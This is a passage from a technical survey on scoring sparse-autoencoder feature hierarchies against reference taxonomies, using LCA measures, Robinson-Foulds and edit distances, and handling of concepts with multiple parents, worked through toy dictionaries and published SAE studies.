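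A's answer for robin and owl is also partly right, because animal is a common ancestor of both, though not the lowest. We can give partial credit by comparing the full sets of common ancestors, as in Common Ancestor Set distance, one of several measures for tumour trees listed in *The k-Robinson-Foulds Dissimilarity Measures for Comparison of Labeled Trees* (2023). If we average the Jaccard overlap of the two sets over all pairs of species, A scores 0.79, B 0.83 and C 1. A gains more than B because "animal" is in every set, so partial credit makes the flat baseline even harder to beat unless the root is left out.

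Comparing LCAs by level instead of by name would be a mistake. *Learning Tree Structures from Leaves For Particle Decay Reconstruction* (2022) represents a tree as a matrix of the LCA's generation for each pair of leaves, counted up from the leaves. This suits particle decays, but not dictionaries with missing levels. In A, animal is one generation above the leaves, as bird and carnivore are in R. The two matrices would therefore agree on the three bird pairs and on dog and cat, where A has the wrong LCA, and disagree on all nine pairs where A has the right one.

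### Grading a classifier's mistake

Kosmopoulos and colleagues use the LCA to shorten the ancestor sets in hierarchical precision and recall. On a tree, let $y$ be an input's true class, $\hat{y}$ the predicted class and $a$ their LCA. The reduced set $Y_{aug}$ contains the nodes on the path from $y$ up to $a$, including both ends, and $\hat{Y}_{aug}$ contains those on the path from $\hat{y}$ up to $a$. Then

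$$P_{LCA}=\frac{|Y_{aug}\cap\hat{Y}_{aug}|}{|\hat{Y}_{aug}|},\qquad R_{LCA}=\frac{|Y_{aug}\cap\hat{Y}_{aug}|}{|Y_{aug}|}$$

and $F_{LCA}$ is their harmonic mean.

Suppose a classifier uses R and labels a photograph of a dog as "whale". The LCA of dog and whale is mammal, so the reduced sets are {dog, carnivore, mammal} and {whale, mammal}. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.40. The full ancestor sets also both contain "animal", which raises F1 to 0.57. If the taxonomy had ten more levels above mammal, the full-set F1 would be 0.89 for the same mistake, while the LCA version would stay at 0.40.

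| True class | Predicted class | LCA | F1, full sets with the root | F1, LCA sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | cat | carnivore | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| owl | robin | bird | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| dog | whale | mammal | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| owl | whale | animal | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With one true and one predicted class, the reduced sets share only the LCA. F1 is therefore $2/(D+2)$, which depends only on $D$, the number of edges between the two classes. *LCA-on-the-Line* (2024), a study of image classifiers, uses such a path distance in some of its experiments, adding the steps from the true class up to the LCA to the steps from the predicted class up to the LCA. Counting only the steps from the true class would give calling a dog a whale twice as large a distance as calling a whale a dog, because dog is one level deeper.

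Whether the reduced sets are an improvement depends on what the score is for. They score confusing dog with cat the same as confusing owl with robin, since both are pairs of siblings. Kiritchenko and colleagues wanted a smaller penalty for confusions deeper in the hierarchy.

The reduced sets have a clearer advantage when a classifier predicts several classes. Suppose it labels a photograph of a dog as both "dog" and "cat", or as both "dog" and "whale". The second mistake is more distant, but F1 with full ancestor sets is 0.89 in both cases because each answer adds one false class. $F_{LCA}$ is 0.80 for the first answer and 0.67 for the second. However, part of this difference comes from counting carnivore as missed in the second case, even though the correct label "dog" implies it.

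An SAE normally makes multiple predictions, and may activate features for mammal, carnivore and dog on the same photograph. Kosmopoulos and colleagues first remove any class that has a descendant in the same set, because predicting extra ancestors would otherwise raise the score. Under this rule, the three features would count as the single prediction "dog", and the score would be the same whether or not the two general features had fired.

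The choice between full and reduced sets seems to have little effect on rankings when the taxonomy is a tree. Kosmopoulos and colleagues ranked 15 text classifiers on a tree-shaped web directory, once with each version of F1, and the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.976, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.853 for 17 classifiers on a taxonomy whose categories could have several parents.

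Both paths come from the reference taxonomy, so the measure tests a classifier, not a learned hierarchy. It could be adapted by treating each feature's learned parent as a prediction of its true parent. Dictionary B puts duck under mammal instead of bird, and the lowest common ancestor of those two parents is animal, so duck's precision and recall are both 1/2. A puts robin directly under animal, which gives robin a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Averaged over the six species, A has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.44. B scores 0.92 on both, and C scores 1 on both if unmatched parents are skipped. As with ancestor pairs, missing levels lower only the recall.

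### Placing a feature by its images

LCAs can also locate a single feature in a taxonomy. The evaluator collects the inputs that activate the feature, looks up their human labels, and finds the LCA of those labels. This method doesn't require the feature to have a name or a parent. Published LCA measurements on real SAEs have used it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a Matryoshka SAE on embeddings of iNaturalist photographs. Its nested dictionaries had 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features, sizes chosen to correspond to the numbers of groups at the top five levels of the species taxonomy. For each feature, they took the 16 photographs that activated it most strongly, found the LCA of each of the 120 pairs, and averaged the LCA depths. Depths 1 to 5 are kingdom, phylum, class, order and family.

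| Matryoshka level | Average LCA depth | Depth if levels matched ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first 3 features) | 3.33 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.85 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.86 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.06 | 5 |

Pach and colleagues conclude that depth correlates with level, which suggests to them that the Matryoshka hierarchy can be aligned with the human one. The evidence is weak. Average depth first falls from 3.33 to 2.92, when it should rise, and it rises by only 0.01 from level 2 to level 3. The first average is based on only three features. If the five averages were shuffled at random, 5 of the 120 possible orders would follow the levels at least as closely as the real one does.

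The averages also span only 1.14 ranks, whereas they would span four if each Matryoshka level corresponded to one rank. This may be partly because only the top 16 photographs were used. A feature could fire on all animals but most strongly on songbirds, and its top photographs would then place it several ranks too deep. Sampling from the feature's whole range of activations would test its generality more fairly.

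The monosemanticity score, a second measure in the same experiment, does rise at every step, from an average of 0.06 at level 0 to 0.24 at level 4. It is the average similarity between images, as measured by another vision model, with more weight on images that activate the feature strongly. The rise supports the claim that later features are more specialised, but the score doesn't use the taxonomy, so it can't show that they specialise along biological lines.

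### Coverage of ImageNet categories

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, ask whether the classes that activate a feature fill a whole WordNet category. A hypernym is a more general category, so their "lowest common hypernym" is an LCA for a set of classes. Let $C_k$ be the set of ImageNet classes on which feature $k$ fires, and $L(h)$ the set of ImageNet classes at or below category $h$. The lowest common hypernym is the smallest category that contains every class in $C_k$:

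$$h_k=\underset{h:\,C_k\subseteq L(h)}{\operatorname{argmin}}\;|L(h)|$$

They then compute

$$\text{height}=\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\omega\in C_k}\text{dist}(\omega,h_k),\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

Height is the average number of steps from the classes up to the category, and it indicates how general the feature is. Coverage is the share of the category's classes on which the feature fires. In R, a feature that fires on robin and owl has bird as its lowest common hypernym, a height of 1 and a coverage of 2/3.

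They trained SAEs on all 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision model that learned from unlabelled images, and compared the SAE features with the model's own dimensions and with random directions:

| | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 479 | 593 | 491,520 |
| Random directions | 6 | 6 | 491,520 |
| DINOv2's own dimensions | 0 | 0 | 61,440 |

None of DINOv2's own dimensions had a coverage above 0.99. There are fewer of them than SAE features, but that doesn't explain the result, because about 60 would have passed 0.99 at the SAE features' rate. SAE features clearly match WordNet categories more often than chance would predict. But the 479 that passed 0.99 are only about 0.1% of all SAE features, a total that includes features from early layers, where the SAEs had little to learn.

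Perfect coverage can also be easy to reach. A feature that fires on only one class always has a coverage of 1, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge, and it's unclear whether the 479 include such features. Small categories are easy to cover too. One learned feature fires on orcas and grey whales, the only two whale classes in ImageNet-1k. Any feature that fires on exactly those two classes has perfect coverage, whereas a bird feature would have to fire on dozens. Reporting the number of classes in each category would help readers judge the scores.

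*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) examines how the categories emerge across layers. The SAEs take as input DINOv2's class token, a vector that gathers information about the whole image. In early layers this vector was easy to reconstruct with very few active features, but a linear classifier could not use it to recognise ImageNet classes, so it evidently contained little information about the image yet.

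By layer 24, most features fired either on one class or on many dissimilar ones. One exception was a feature that fired on seven bird species and had a coverage of 0.119. Later layers had more features with high coverage. Layer 36 had 90 features, out of 12,288, that fired on more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. These included features for sharks and rays, woodwind instruments and warships.

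The paper's discussion section says that early layers aligned more strongly with the hierarchy, which contradicts these results and is probably an error. Both papers report the same 90 features at layer 36, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. This part of their work also covers only one vision model.

### One stray image

A single unrelated class can move a lowest common hypernym almost to the root. The bird feature with a coverage of 0.119 fired on seven species, which implies that ImageNet has about 59 bird classes. A perfect bird feature would fire on all 59 and have a coverage of 1. If it also fired on one class of car, the lowest common hypernym would include nearly every class in ImageNet, and coverage would fall to about 0.06. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that coverage over-penalizes features that are coherent apart from one class.

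Averaging LCA depth over pairs, as Pach and colleagues do, reduces the effect of a single outlier. Suppose 15 of a feature's top 16 photographs show different genera from one family, which is at depth 5 in the taxonomy, and the last shows a plant. The LCA of all 16 is the root, at depth 0. But only the 15 pairs that include the plant have an LCA at the root. The other 105 have an LCA at depth 5, so the average depth over all 120 pairs is 4.38.

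Very different sets of images can produce the same average depth. If eight photographs show one species of beetle and eight show one species of orchid, 56 pairs meet at the species level, depth 7, and 64 meet at the root. The average is 3.27, close to the 3.33 for the first Matryoshka level, so the feature would appear to represent a class or an order. Showing the distribution of pair depths would reveal the two clusters, one at the root and one at the species level.

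A better way to place a feature is to choose the category with the highest F1, the same score used earlier to match features to concepts. For the bird feature with one stray car class, F1 for bird is 0.99 if we count classes. The feature stays at bird, and its score falls only slightly. We could also remove many strays by counting a class only if the feature fires on a minimum share of that class's photographs.

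### Depths that are not comparable

LCA depth depends on how finely the taxonomy's makers divided each branch. In R, bird has depth 1 and carnivore has depth 2, although both are directly above species. Depths are easier to interpret in a species taxonomy with fixed ranks than in WordNet, where dog is eight or thirteen steps from the root depending on the path.

One correction is to divide by the depths of the two concepts being compared. Wu and Palmer, in *Verb Semantics and Lexical Selection*, proposed this to help software choose Chinese translations for English verbs such as "break". Their similarity between concepts $c_1$ and $c_2$, with LCA $c_3$, is

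$$\text{sim}(c_1,c_2)=\frac{2N_3}{N_1+N_2+2N_3}=\frac{2\,d(c_3)}{d(c_1)+d(c_2)}$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the distances from the two concepts up to their LCA and $N_3$ is the distance from there to the root. The second form, from *Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy* (2011), uses depths $d$ directly.

With the root at depth 0, robin and owl have a similarity of 2/4 = 0.50, and dog and cat have a similarity of 4/6 = 0.67. These values are closer together than the raw depths of the common ancestors, 1 and 2, but they still differ. The correction works fully only if one branch is a uniformly stretched version of another. If every step in a branch became two steps, the depths of both animals and their common ancestor would double, and the similarity would not change.

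On a tree, Wu–Palmer similarity equals Kiritchenko and colleagues' hierarchical F1 when there is one true class and one predicted class. If each concept's ancestor set includes the concept itself but not the root, the size of the set is the concept's depth, and the number of ancestors two concepts share is the depth of their LCA. Counting depth from 1 instead of 0 is equivalent to including the root in these sets. It raises the similarity of an owl and a dog, which share only the root, from 0 to 0.29.

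*Hierarchical Scoring for Machine Learning Classifier Error Impact Evaluation* (2025) describes another correction, which gives all leaves the same depth by weighting the edges so that every path from the root to a leaf adds up to 1. The score for two concepts is the total weight from the root to their LCA. A correct prediction of an inner node therefore scores less than 1, so the paper calls the measure unsuitable when true classes can be inner nodes.

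Information content avoids counting levels. *LCA-on-the-Line* assigns each category $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the share of the dataset's classes below it. In R, bird has 1 bit and carnivore has 1.58, and adding levels above them would change neither value. But the values depend on which classes the dataset includes. ImageNet-1k has about 120 dog breeds but only 59 kinds of bird, so "dog" has about 3.1 bits and "bird" 4.1, as if dogs were the broader category.

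### Placements and learned edges

Correct placements don't show that a dictionary's edges are correct. If every feature in A fires on exactly the species its name implies, all seven have a coverage of 1, even if A's edges are shuffled so that robin is the parent of whale. A Matryoshka SAE has levels but no edges, so Pach and colleagues could not have tested any. Olson and colleagues likewise score each feature on its own.

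Grandien and colleagues do score edges, though without a reference taxonomy. One of their measures uses the monosemanticity score $s_m$ to check whether a parent $p$ is more general than its child $c$:

$$s_{ha}(p,c)=\mathbf{1}\left[s_m(p)<s_m(c)\right]$$

Another test measures how often a parent fires at least as strongly as its child when both are active. Such tests can find edges that point the wrong way or behave oddly. They can't show that a taxonomist would agree with an edge, because a general vehicle feature could pass the first test as the parent of a robin feature.

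The two approaches could be combined by placing both ends of each learned edge in the taxonomy and checking that the child's place is at or below the parent's. Placing features by lowest common ancestor can let false edges pass. If B's mammal feature fires on duck, whale, dog and cat, it is placed at animal, and the false edge from mammal to duck passes because duck is below animal. Placing features by F1 puts this one at mammal, which scores 0.86 against 0.80 for animal, so the edge fails. With F1 placement, all six of A's edges pass, as do eight of B's nine and all 14 of C's. "Pet" passes despite having no counterpart in R, because it fires on the same species as carnivore.

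## Concepts with more than one parent

In dictionary C, dog and cat each have two parents, carnivore and pet. So far we have handled this by dropping one pair of links, merging the two parents into one cluster, or skipping "pet". These workarounds are easy when the reference is a tree and only two concepts are affected, but in practice both hierarchies may be DAGs.

Only a few percent of WordNet's noun synsets have more than one direct parent, but everything below such a synset also has more than one route to the root. For example, "dog" has two parents, so each of the roughly 120 dog breeds in ImageNet-1k, or 12% of its classes, has at least two routes.

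Multiple parents are much more common in inferred feature graphs. Grandien and colleagues extracted graphs from TopK SAEs trained on the output of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The graphs averaged 2,120 features and 3,011 edges. A tree with 2,120 nodes has only 2,119 edges, so at least about 30% of the edges must give a feature an additional parent. For EWG-SAE, another design, the share is at least 63%.

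Many of these extra parents are doubtful, because the coverage test accepts overly frequent features as parents, such as the PCA feature that Cao and colleagues found. Shen and colleagues checked whether relations between features held on unseen activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. In a graph extracted from a plain SAE, 72% of single-parent relations held, compared with 33% of multi-parent ones.

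More convincing cases come from Shen and colleagues' own design, AG-SAE, which chooses each feature's parents as a set. The set must explain the feature better than any smaller set or any other set of the same size. About 24% of the features with a parent had more than one. For example, feature 7707 fires on mentions of appellants in lawsuits, and its three parents fire on phrases about appeals courts, forms of the word "appeal", and terms for the parties to a case. All three parents fired on 442 of the 484 tokens where feature 7707 fired. Feature 7707 fired on 99% of the tokens where all three parents fired, but on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent fired. It is close to the intersection of three broader concepts, and a tree could show only one of them as its parent.

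### Keeping one parent

The simplest way to handle a concept with more than one parent is to keep only one of its incoming edges. Doing this for every such concept gives a tree or a collection of trees, so every metric in the earlier sections applies, but the scores depend on which edges are kept.

If dog and cat keep carnivore as their parent, C has the same scores as before, with an edit distance of 3, an RF distance of 0 (treating dog as a leaf) and the correct LCA for all 15 pairs of species.

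If dog and cat keep pet, carnivore becomes a childless node. The cheapest way to turn R into this tree takes six edits:

1. Delete mammal.
2. Relabel carnivore as "pet".
3. Insert a new mammal node above whale.
4. Insert a new, childless carnivore node under mammal.
5. Insert "leashed dog" under dog.
6. Insert "sleeping dog" under dog.

No mapping costs less than 6. If dog or cat pairs with its namesake, neither mammal nor carnivore can, so at most eight nodes can pair with a node of the same name, which costs 10 + 13 − 16 = 7. Pairing carnivore with pet adds a ninth pair but requires one relabelling, bringing the cost to 6. Pairing all ten nodes of R would require five relabellings and cost 8.

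The RF distance is only 1, because the pet cluster contains dog and cat, as R's carnivore cluster does, and only the mammal cluster is missing. LCA agreement falls to 12 of 15 pairs, because the LCA of dog and cat is no longer carnivore, and the LCA of either one with whale is no longer mammal. In the previous section, C matched R on 14 pairs even with pet as the LCA of dog and cat, because the route through carnivore still connected them to whale.

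Dog and cat could also keep different parents. Suppose the rule is to keep the parent with the highest coverage, and carnivore narrowly wins for dog while pet narrowly wins for cat. The two species then end up on different branches:

| Parents kept in C | Edit distance | RF distance | LCA agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| carnivore for both | 3 | 0 | 15/15 |
| pet for both | 6 | 1 | 12/15 |
| carnivore for dog, pet for cat | 5 | 3 | 13/15 |

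The mixed choice has the worst RF distance, equal to that of the flat dictionary A. It loses both the mammal and carnivore clusters and adds a false cluster of dog and whale.

C can be reduced to a tree in only four ways, but Shen and colleagues' graph has 1,670 features with several parents and can be reduced in more than 10^500 ways. Keeping whichever parent the reference also has would use the reference itself to raise the score, and a graph with many spurious edges would have the most parents to choose from. Fixing a rule in advance is safer, and scoring a random sample of other reductions would show how much the rule matters.

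Shen and colleagues scored one Matryoshka SAE twice, once as a DAG and once as a tree in which each feature kept only its best parent. The share of single-parent relations that held on unseen activations was 60% in the DAG and 48% in the tree. The tree's share may be lower because its single-parent relations include those of features that had several parents in the DAG.

### Copying the node

Another response is to copy the node and everything below it under each parent. This keeps all the relations and produces a tree. C grows from 13 nodes to 17, and its edit distance from R rises to 7, because the second copies of dog, cat, "leashed dog" and "sleeping dog" each require one insertion. Copies can multiply quickly; if each of ten successive levels has two routes down, the concept at the bottom appears 1,024 times.

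Copying also produces repeated labels, which most leaf-based metrics do not allow. *The Complexity of Comparing Multiply-Labelled Trees by Extending Phylogenetic-Tree Metrics* (Lafond, El-Mabrouk et al., 2018) studies the standard way to extend a metric to such trees, which is to number the copies so that every leaf has its own label (dog 1, dog 2 and so on) and take the smallest distance over all possible numberings. If 20 concepts appear twice in both trees, there are about a million numberings to consider.

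Computing this minimum is NP-complete for RF distance, even when both trees are binary, and for path distance, which adds up the differences between the two trees in the path length between each pair of leaves. The proof for path distance starts from the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into $m$ groups with equal sums. One tree has a cluster of leaves for each number, with as many leaves as the number, and the other has $m$ clusters of equal size. All leaves have the same label, so any leaf can be matched with any other. With suitable branch lengths, each pair of leaves adds 1 to the distance, or 3 if the two leaves share a cluster in the first tree but are matched to different clusters in the second. The distance therefore reaches its lowest possible value only if the numbers can be divided equally, and no fast method is known for deciding that.

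The hardness proofs use trees in which every leaf has the same label, whereas a feature hierarchy would usually have only a few copies of each concept. Lafond and colleagues also show that the extended RF distance is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time grows faster than polynomially only with the distance, so comparing two similar hierarchies may still be manageable. For unordered edit distance, copying concepts reintroduces the repeated labels that its hardness proofs rely on.

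A more basic problem is that the extension requires both trees to have the same number of copies of each label. R has one dog and the expanded C has two, so we would have to remove one of C's copies, which again means choosing a parent.

The maximum agreement subtree avoids this. It is the largest set of leaves that both trees arrange the same way, and an algorithm can find it in polynomial time for two trees with repeated labels, even if they have different numbers of leaves. C agrees with R on all six species if we use the copies under carnivore. B agrees on five, all but the duck, and A agrees only on the three birds. But the measure leaves out the copies under pet, so the second parent doesn't affect the score.

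### Comparing sets of nodes

Ancestor-pair precision and recall, edge scores and the cotopy measures work on any DAG, not only trees. RF distance does too, if we define it as a comparison of two sets of clusters. These metrics keep every parent and are easy to compute, but a set can discard information, as when RF distance counts carnivore and pet as one cluster.

Biologists have the same problem with hybrid species, which descend from two parent species. Cardona, Rosselló and Valiente (2007), in *Comparison of Tree-Child Phylogenetic Networks*, replace each cluster with a list of path counts. For a node $u$ and leaves $1,\ldots,n$,

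$$\mu(u)=(m_1(u),\ldots,m_n(u))$$

where $m_i(u)$ is the number of different paths from $u$ down to leaf $i$. The distance between two networks is the number of lists found in one and not in the other, counting repeats:

$$d_\mu(N_1,N_2)=|\mu(N_1)\,\triangle\,\mu(N_2)|$$

With the leaves in the order robin, owl, duck, dog, cat, whale, the inner nodes have these lists:

| Node | R | C, dog as a leaf |
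|---|---|---|
| animal | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 1 |
| bird | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| mammal | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| carnivore | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| pet | none | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 |

The two lists for animal differ and pet's list is extra, so the distance between C and R is 3. In a tree, every count is 0 or 1, and the distance equals the RF distance.

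Cardona and colleagues prove that the path-count distance is a proper metric for tree-child networks, in which every inner node has at least one child with no other parent. Two such networks are at distance zero only if they are identical apart from the names of inner nodes. An earlier measure, based on dividing the leaves into three groups, could not distinguish two five-leaf tree-child networks that are at path-count distance 2.

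C is not a tree-child network, because carnivore and pet share both their children. A variant of C could make pet the only parent of carnivore and put dog and cat directly under both carnivore and mammal. Every node would have the same path counts as in C, so the distance between the two graphs would be zero, even though carnivore would no longer be under mammal. C would be a tree-child network if carnivore and pet each had a child of their own, such as wolf for carnivore and goldfish for pet. SAE training doesn't guarantee this condition, and features with several parents are common enough that many inferred graphs will probably fail it.

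*Phylogenetic tree distance computation over succinct representations* (Branco, Vaz and Francisco, 2023) extends RF distance to account for labels on inner nodes by including in each cluster the labels of the node itself and of all the nodes below it. The copy of R with "bird" and "mammal" swapped is then at distance 4 from R instead of 0.

Their method is for trees, but the same clusters can be listed for a DAG. If every node has a unique label, each cluster contains exactly one label that doesn't appear in any smaller cluster inside it, and that label belongs to the cluster's node. The clusters therefore determine which nodes are above which, so two DAGs with the same clusters have the same ancestor pairs and can differ only in redundant edges. The variant of C is easy to detect this way, because its mammal cluster no longer contains the label "carnivore". Where the matching is reliable,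 labelled clusters or ancestor pairs are therefore better than path counts. Ancestor pairs also give partial credit.

### Transitive reduction

Transitive reduction deletes every edge that a longer path makes redundant, and a DAG has only one possible reduction.

Coverage tests produce many redundant edges. If every feature in R fired perfectly, animal would cover dog just as well as carnivore does, so the test would draw a direct edge for each of R's 18 ancestor pairs. Only nine of those edges are in R. Reduction removes the other nine:

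| | Before reduction | After reduction |
|---|---|---|
| R: edge precision | 9/18 = 0.50 | 9/9 = 1 |
| R: ancestor-pair precision | 18/18 = 1 | 18/18 = 1 |
| C: edge precision | 9/31 = 0.29 | 9/14 = 0.64 |
| C: ancestor-pair precision | 18/31 = 0.58 | 18/31 = 0.58 |

Adding an edge between two concepts that are already connected by a path leaves ancestor-pair scores the same but changes path counts. For example, a direct edge from animal to dog in R gives animal a second path to dog, and the new graph has a path-count distance of 2 from the original. Path counts, like edge scores, are therefore comparable only after a transitive reduction of both hierarchies.

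Grandien and colleagues report that their pruning and reduction steps did not change their main findings. But their measures don't compare edges with a reference, so this result doesn't show that edge precision was unaffected.

Ancestor pairs have a different weakness because they can include relations that fail the coverage test. Suppose a carnivore feature fires on 1,000 inputs, 50 of them dogs, and a mammal feature fires on the other 950. At a threshold of 0.9, carnivore goes under mammal (coverage 0.95) and dog goes under carnivore (coverage 1). This makes mammal an ancestor of dog, and the pair counts as correct even though the mammal feature never fires on a dog. Ancestor-pair scores can therefore hide feature absorption unless the evaluator also checks coverage for each pair directly.

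### Several lowest common ancestors

In C, dog and cat have two LCAs, carnivore and pet, so LCA agreement needs a rule for comparing sets. C matches the reference on 14 of 15 pairs if the sets must be identical, and on all 15 if one shared LCA is enough. Scoring each pair by the Jaccard overlap of its two sets gives a total of 14.5.

Kosmopoulos and colleagues choose LCAs by the shortest path between the two nodes instead of by depth. For dog and whale in C, the route through mammal has three edges and the route through pet and animal has four, so the LCA is mammal. For dog and cat, the routes through carnivore and pet both have two edges, so carnivore and pet both remain as LCAs.

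Such ties can inflate a classifier's score. If C were the reference and a classifier called a dog a cat, the sets {dog, carnivore, pet} and {cat, carnivore, pet} would give an F1 of 0.67. The same mistake scores 0.50 in R. Kosmopoulos and colleagues therefore keep only enough LCAs to connect the true and predicted classes, which brings the score in C back to 0.50. In a larger example of theirs, removing one unnecessary LCA lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.50. Finding the best selection is slow, so they use an approximation.

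The lowest common ancestor (LCA) rule also prevents an irrelevant second parent from changing the score. In the example where an extra parent lowers hierarchical precision from 2/3 to 1/2, LCA precision stays at 1/2.

The shortest route is not always the most informative. Suppose both R and C had "canine" between carnivore and dog and "feline" between carnivore and cat. In C, the route from dog to cat would have four edges through carnivore but still only two through pet, so the rule would give pet as the LCA, although carnivore is deeper and is the LCA in R. Deleting "pet" as an unmatched feature and connecting its children to animal would give a worse result, because the new two-edge route would make animal the LCA. A transitive reduction then deletes the new edges and leaves carnivore as the only LCA. For comparing hierarchies, it seems better to keep every common ancestor that has no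 other common ancestor below it, and to use shortest paths only for grading classifiers.

### What single-parent designs lose

H-SAE, HSAE and Tree SAE allow each feature at most one parent, so scoring them requires none of these adjustments. This limit doesn't lower their scores against a species tree and may even raise them, since a second parent such as "pet" would count as an error unless the evaluator excluded unmatched features.

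A tree's recall is limited when the reference is a DAG. Suppose we add "pet" to R, above dog and cat. The new reference has 11 nodes, 12 edges and 21 ancestor pairs. A tree with the same nodes has only 10 edges, so its edge recall can't exceed 10/12, or 0.83. If the tree puts dog and cat under carnivore, it misses two ancestor pairs and its pair recall is 0.90. If it puts them under pet, it misses four and its pair recall is 0.81. Precision is 1 in both cases.

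In WordNet, a tree that puts dog under canine loses one of dog's 14 ancestors, while a tree that puts it under domestic animal loses six. Every breed below dog loses the same ancestors. A tree can still have high edge recall because few noun synsets have a second parent, but choosing one parent for a concept near the top of a large branch can remove many ancestor pairs.

The single-parent limit may not be the main problem in practice. Shen and colleagues built a synthetic model with 24 features, of which eight had no parents, eight had one and eight had two. A perfect single-parent design would recover 16 of the 24 parent sets in full. HSAE recovered 10 and Tree SAE recovered 8, and each got only two of the eight single-parent sets right. Tree SAE fell short partly because it learned only 10 of the 24 features. HSAE learned 23, so most of its errors were in the edges.

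Allowing several parents doesn't guarantee better relations. For the SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Shen and colleagues counted relations that passed three tests: the relation held on unseen activations, the child added something beyond its parents, and a language model that didn't know which method had produced the feature labels judged that they made sense together.

| Method | Parents allowed | Passed all three tests |
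|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | several | 70% |
| HSAE | one | 51% |
| Plain SAE, edges added afterwards | several | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, edges added afterwards | several | 25% |
| Tree SAE | one | 19% |

The first two tests resemble the criteria that AG-SAE uses to choose parents, so they probably favour AG-SAE. None of the three tests uses a human taxonomy. Still, HSAE did better than both graphs with edges added afterwards, even though it can't represent a second parent. A DAG reference would lower HSAE's recall for every parent HSAE leaves out, but the other graphs could lose more precision through false parents.

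## How the choice of metric changes which dictionary looks best

The table below lists the main scores for dictionaries A, B and C. For scores that compare leaves, we treat dog as a leaf of C and carnivore as the lowest common ancestor of dog and cat.

| Score | A | B | C | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance, dog and cat kept under carnivore | 3 | 2 | 3 | B, then A and C |
| Edit distance, dog and cat kept under pet | 3 | 2 | 6 | B, A, C |
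| Edit distance ÷ nodes | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 | B, C, A |
| Robinson–Foulds (RF) distance | 3 | 4 | 0 | C, A, B |
| RF ÷ clusters in both trees | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 | C, B, A |
| Least Hierarchical Distance | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 | A, C, B |
| Dendrogram purity (bird, mammal) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | C, B, A |
| Edge F1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.78 | B, C, A |
| Ancestor-pair precision | 1 | 0.94 | 0.58 | A, B, C |
| Ancestor-pair F1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.73 | B, C, A |
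| Ancestor-pair F1, matched features only | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1 | C, B, A |
| LCA agreement | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1 | C, B, A |

Lower is better for the distances, and higher is better for the other metrics. The table includes all six possible rankings of the three dictionaries.

Whether B or C ranks higher depends on how the metric treats unmatched features. C contains every concept and relation in R, plus three features that R lacks. B scores better on edit distance, edge F1 and ancestor-pair F1 because these metrics count the extra features as errors. Leaving those features out raises C's ancestor-pair F1 from 0.73 to 1. C scores better on RF distance and purity because its extra features don't change how the species group together.

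A's rank depends mostly on how each metric treats skipped levels. None of A's six edges is in R, but each links a true ancestor-descendant pair, so its precision is 0 on edges and 1 on ancestor pairs. Least Hierarchical Distance ranks A first because it counts the steps between leaves, and A has very few steps without intermediate levels. The constrained edit distance instead penalizes A, raising its distance from 3 to 9.

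Normalising the RF distance reverses the ranking of A and B. The raw distance favours A because A has no intermediate clusters that could be wrong, but dividing by the total number of clusters in both trees puts B ahead. B's only error is where it places the duck, so the normalised ranking seems more sensible.

A's LCA agreement is close to B's because nine of the 15 pairs meet at the root, and a flat hierarchy like A gets all nine right. On the other six pairs, B gets four right and A gets none.

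Biologists find similar disagreements between metrics. *Cophenetic metrics for phylogenetic trees, after Sokal and Rohlf* (2013) reports a very low rank correlation between RF distance and metrics based on the depths at which leaves join. In *Practical Performance of Tree Comparison Metrics*, Kuhner and Yamato (2014) found that a version of RF that uses branch lengths did best on similar trees, while a metric that ignores branch lengths did best on dissimilar ones. *Tree congruence* (2019) advises against using RF without other metrics to confirm its findings. *The Shape of Word Embeddings* (2024) likewise uses six distances to compare trees built from word embeddings with a reference tree of languages.

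### Six kinds of SAE and seven scores

No published study appears to have scored several real dictionaries against one taxonomy with the metrics in the table. The best evidence that scores conflict on real dictionaries comes from Grandien and colleagues, whose seven scores don't use a reference taxonomy.

They compared six kinds of SAE:

- a standard TopK SAE
- a Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries
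- a Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, meaning nested numbers of active features
- EWG-SAE, which divides its features into separate groups and penalizes activity in each group by a different amount
- MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time to explain whatever the earlier ones left unexplained
- H-SAE, the two-level design by Muchane and colleagues

Each SAE had about 6,144 features, with 64 active per input. The inputs came from captioned web images encoded by CLIP, DINOv2 or Gemma-4 E2B, a small model that handles both text and images. Each input was a whole image for CLIP and DINOv2, and one image patch for Gemma-4. The researchers trained each SAE with three random seeds.

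H-SAE has a built-in graph of 361 parents, each with 16 children. For the other dictionaries, Grandien and colleagues drew edges with the weighted coverage test at a threshold of 0.9, then pruned the graph and applied a transitive reduction. They built each graph on one set of images and scored it on another.

| Score | What it measures | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar the images that activate a feature are | Similarity of two random images |
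| Hierarchical abstractness | Share of edges whose child is more monosemantic than its parent | 0.5 |
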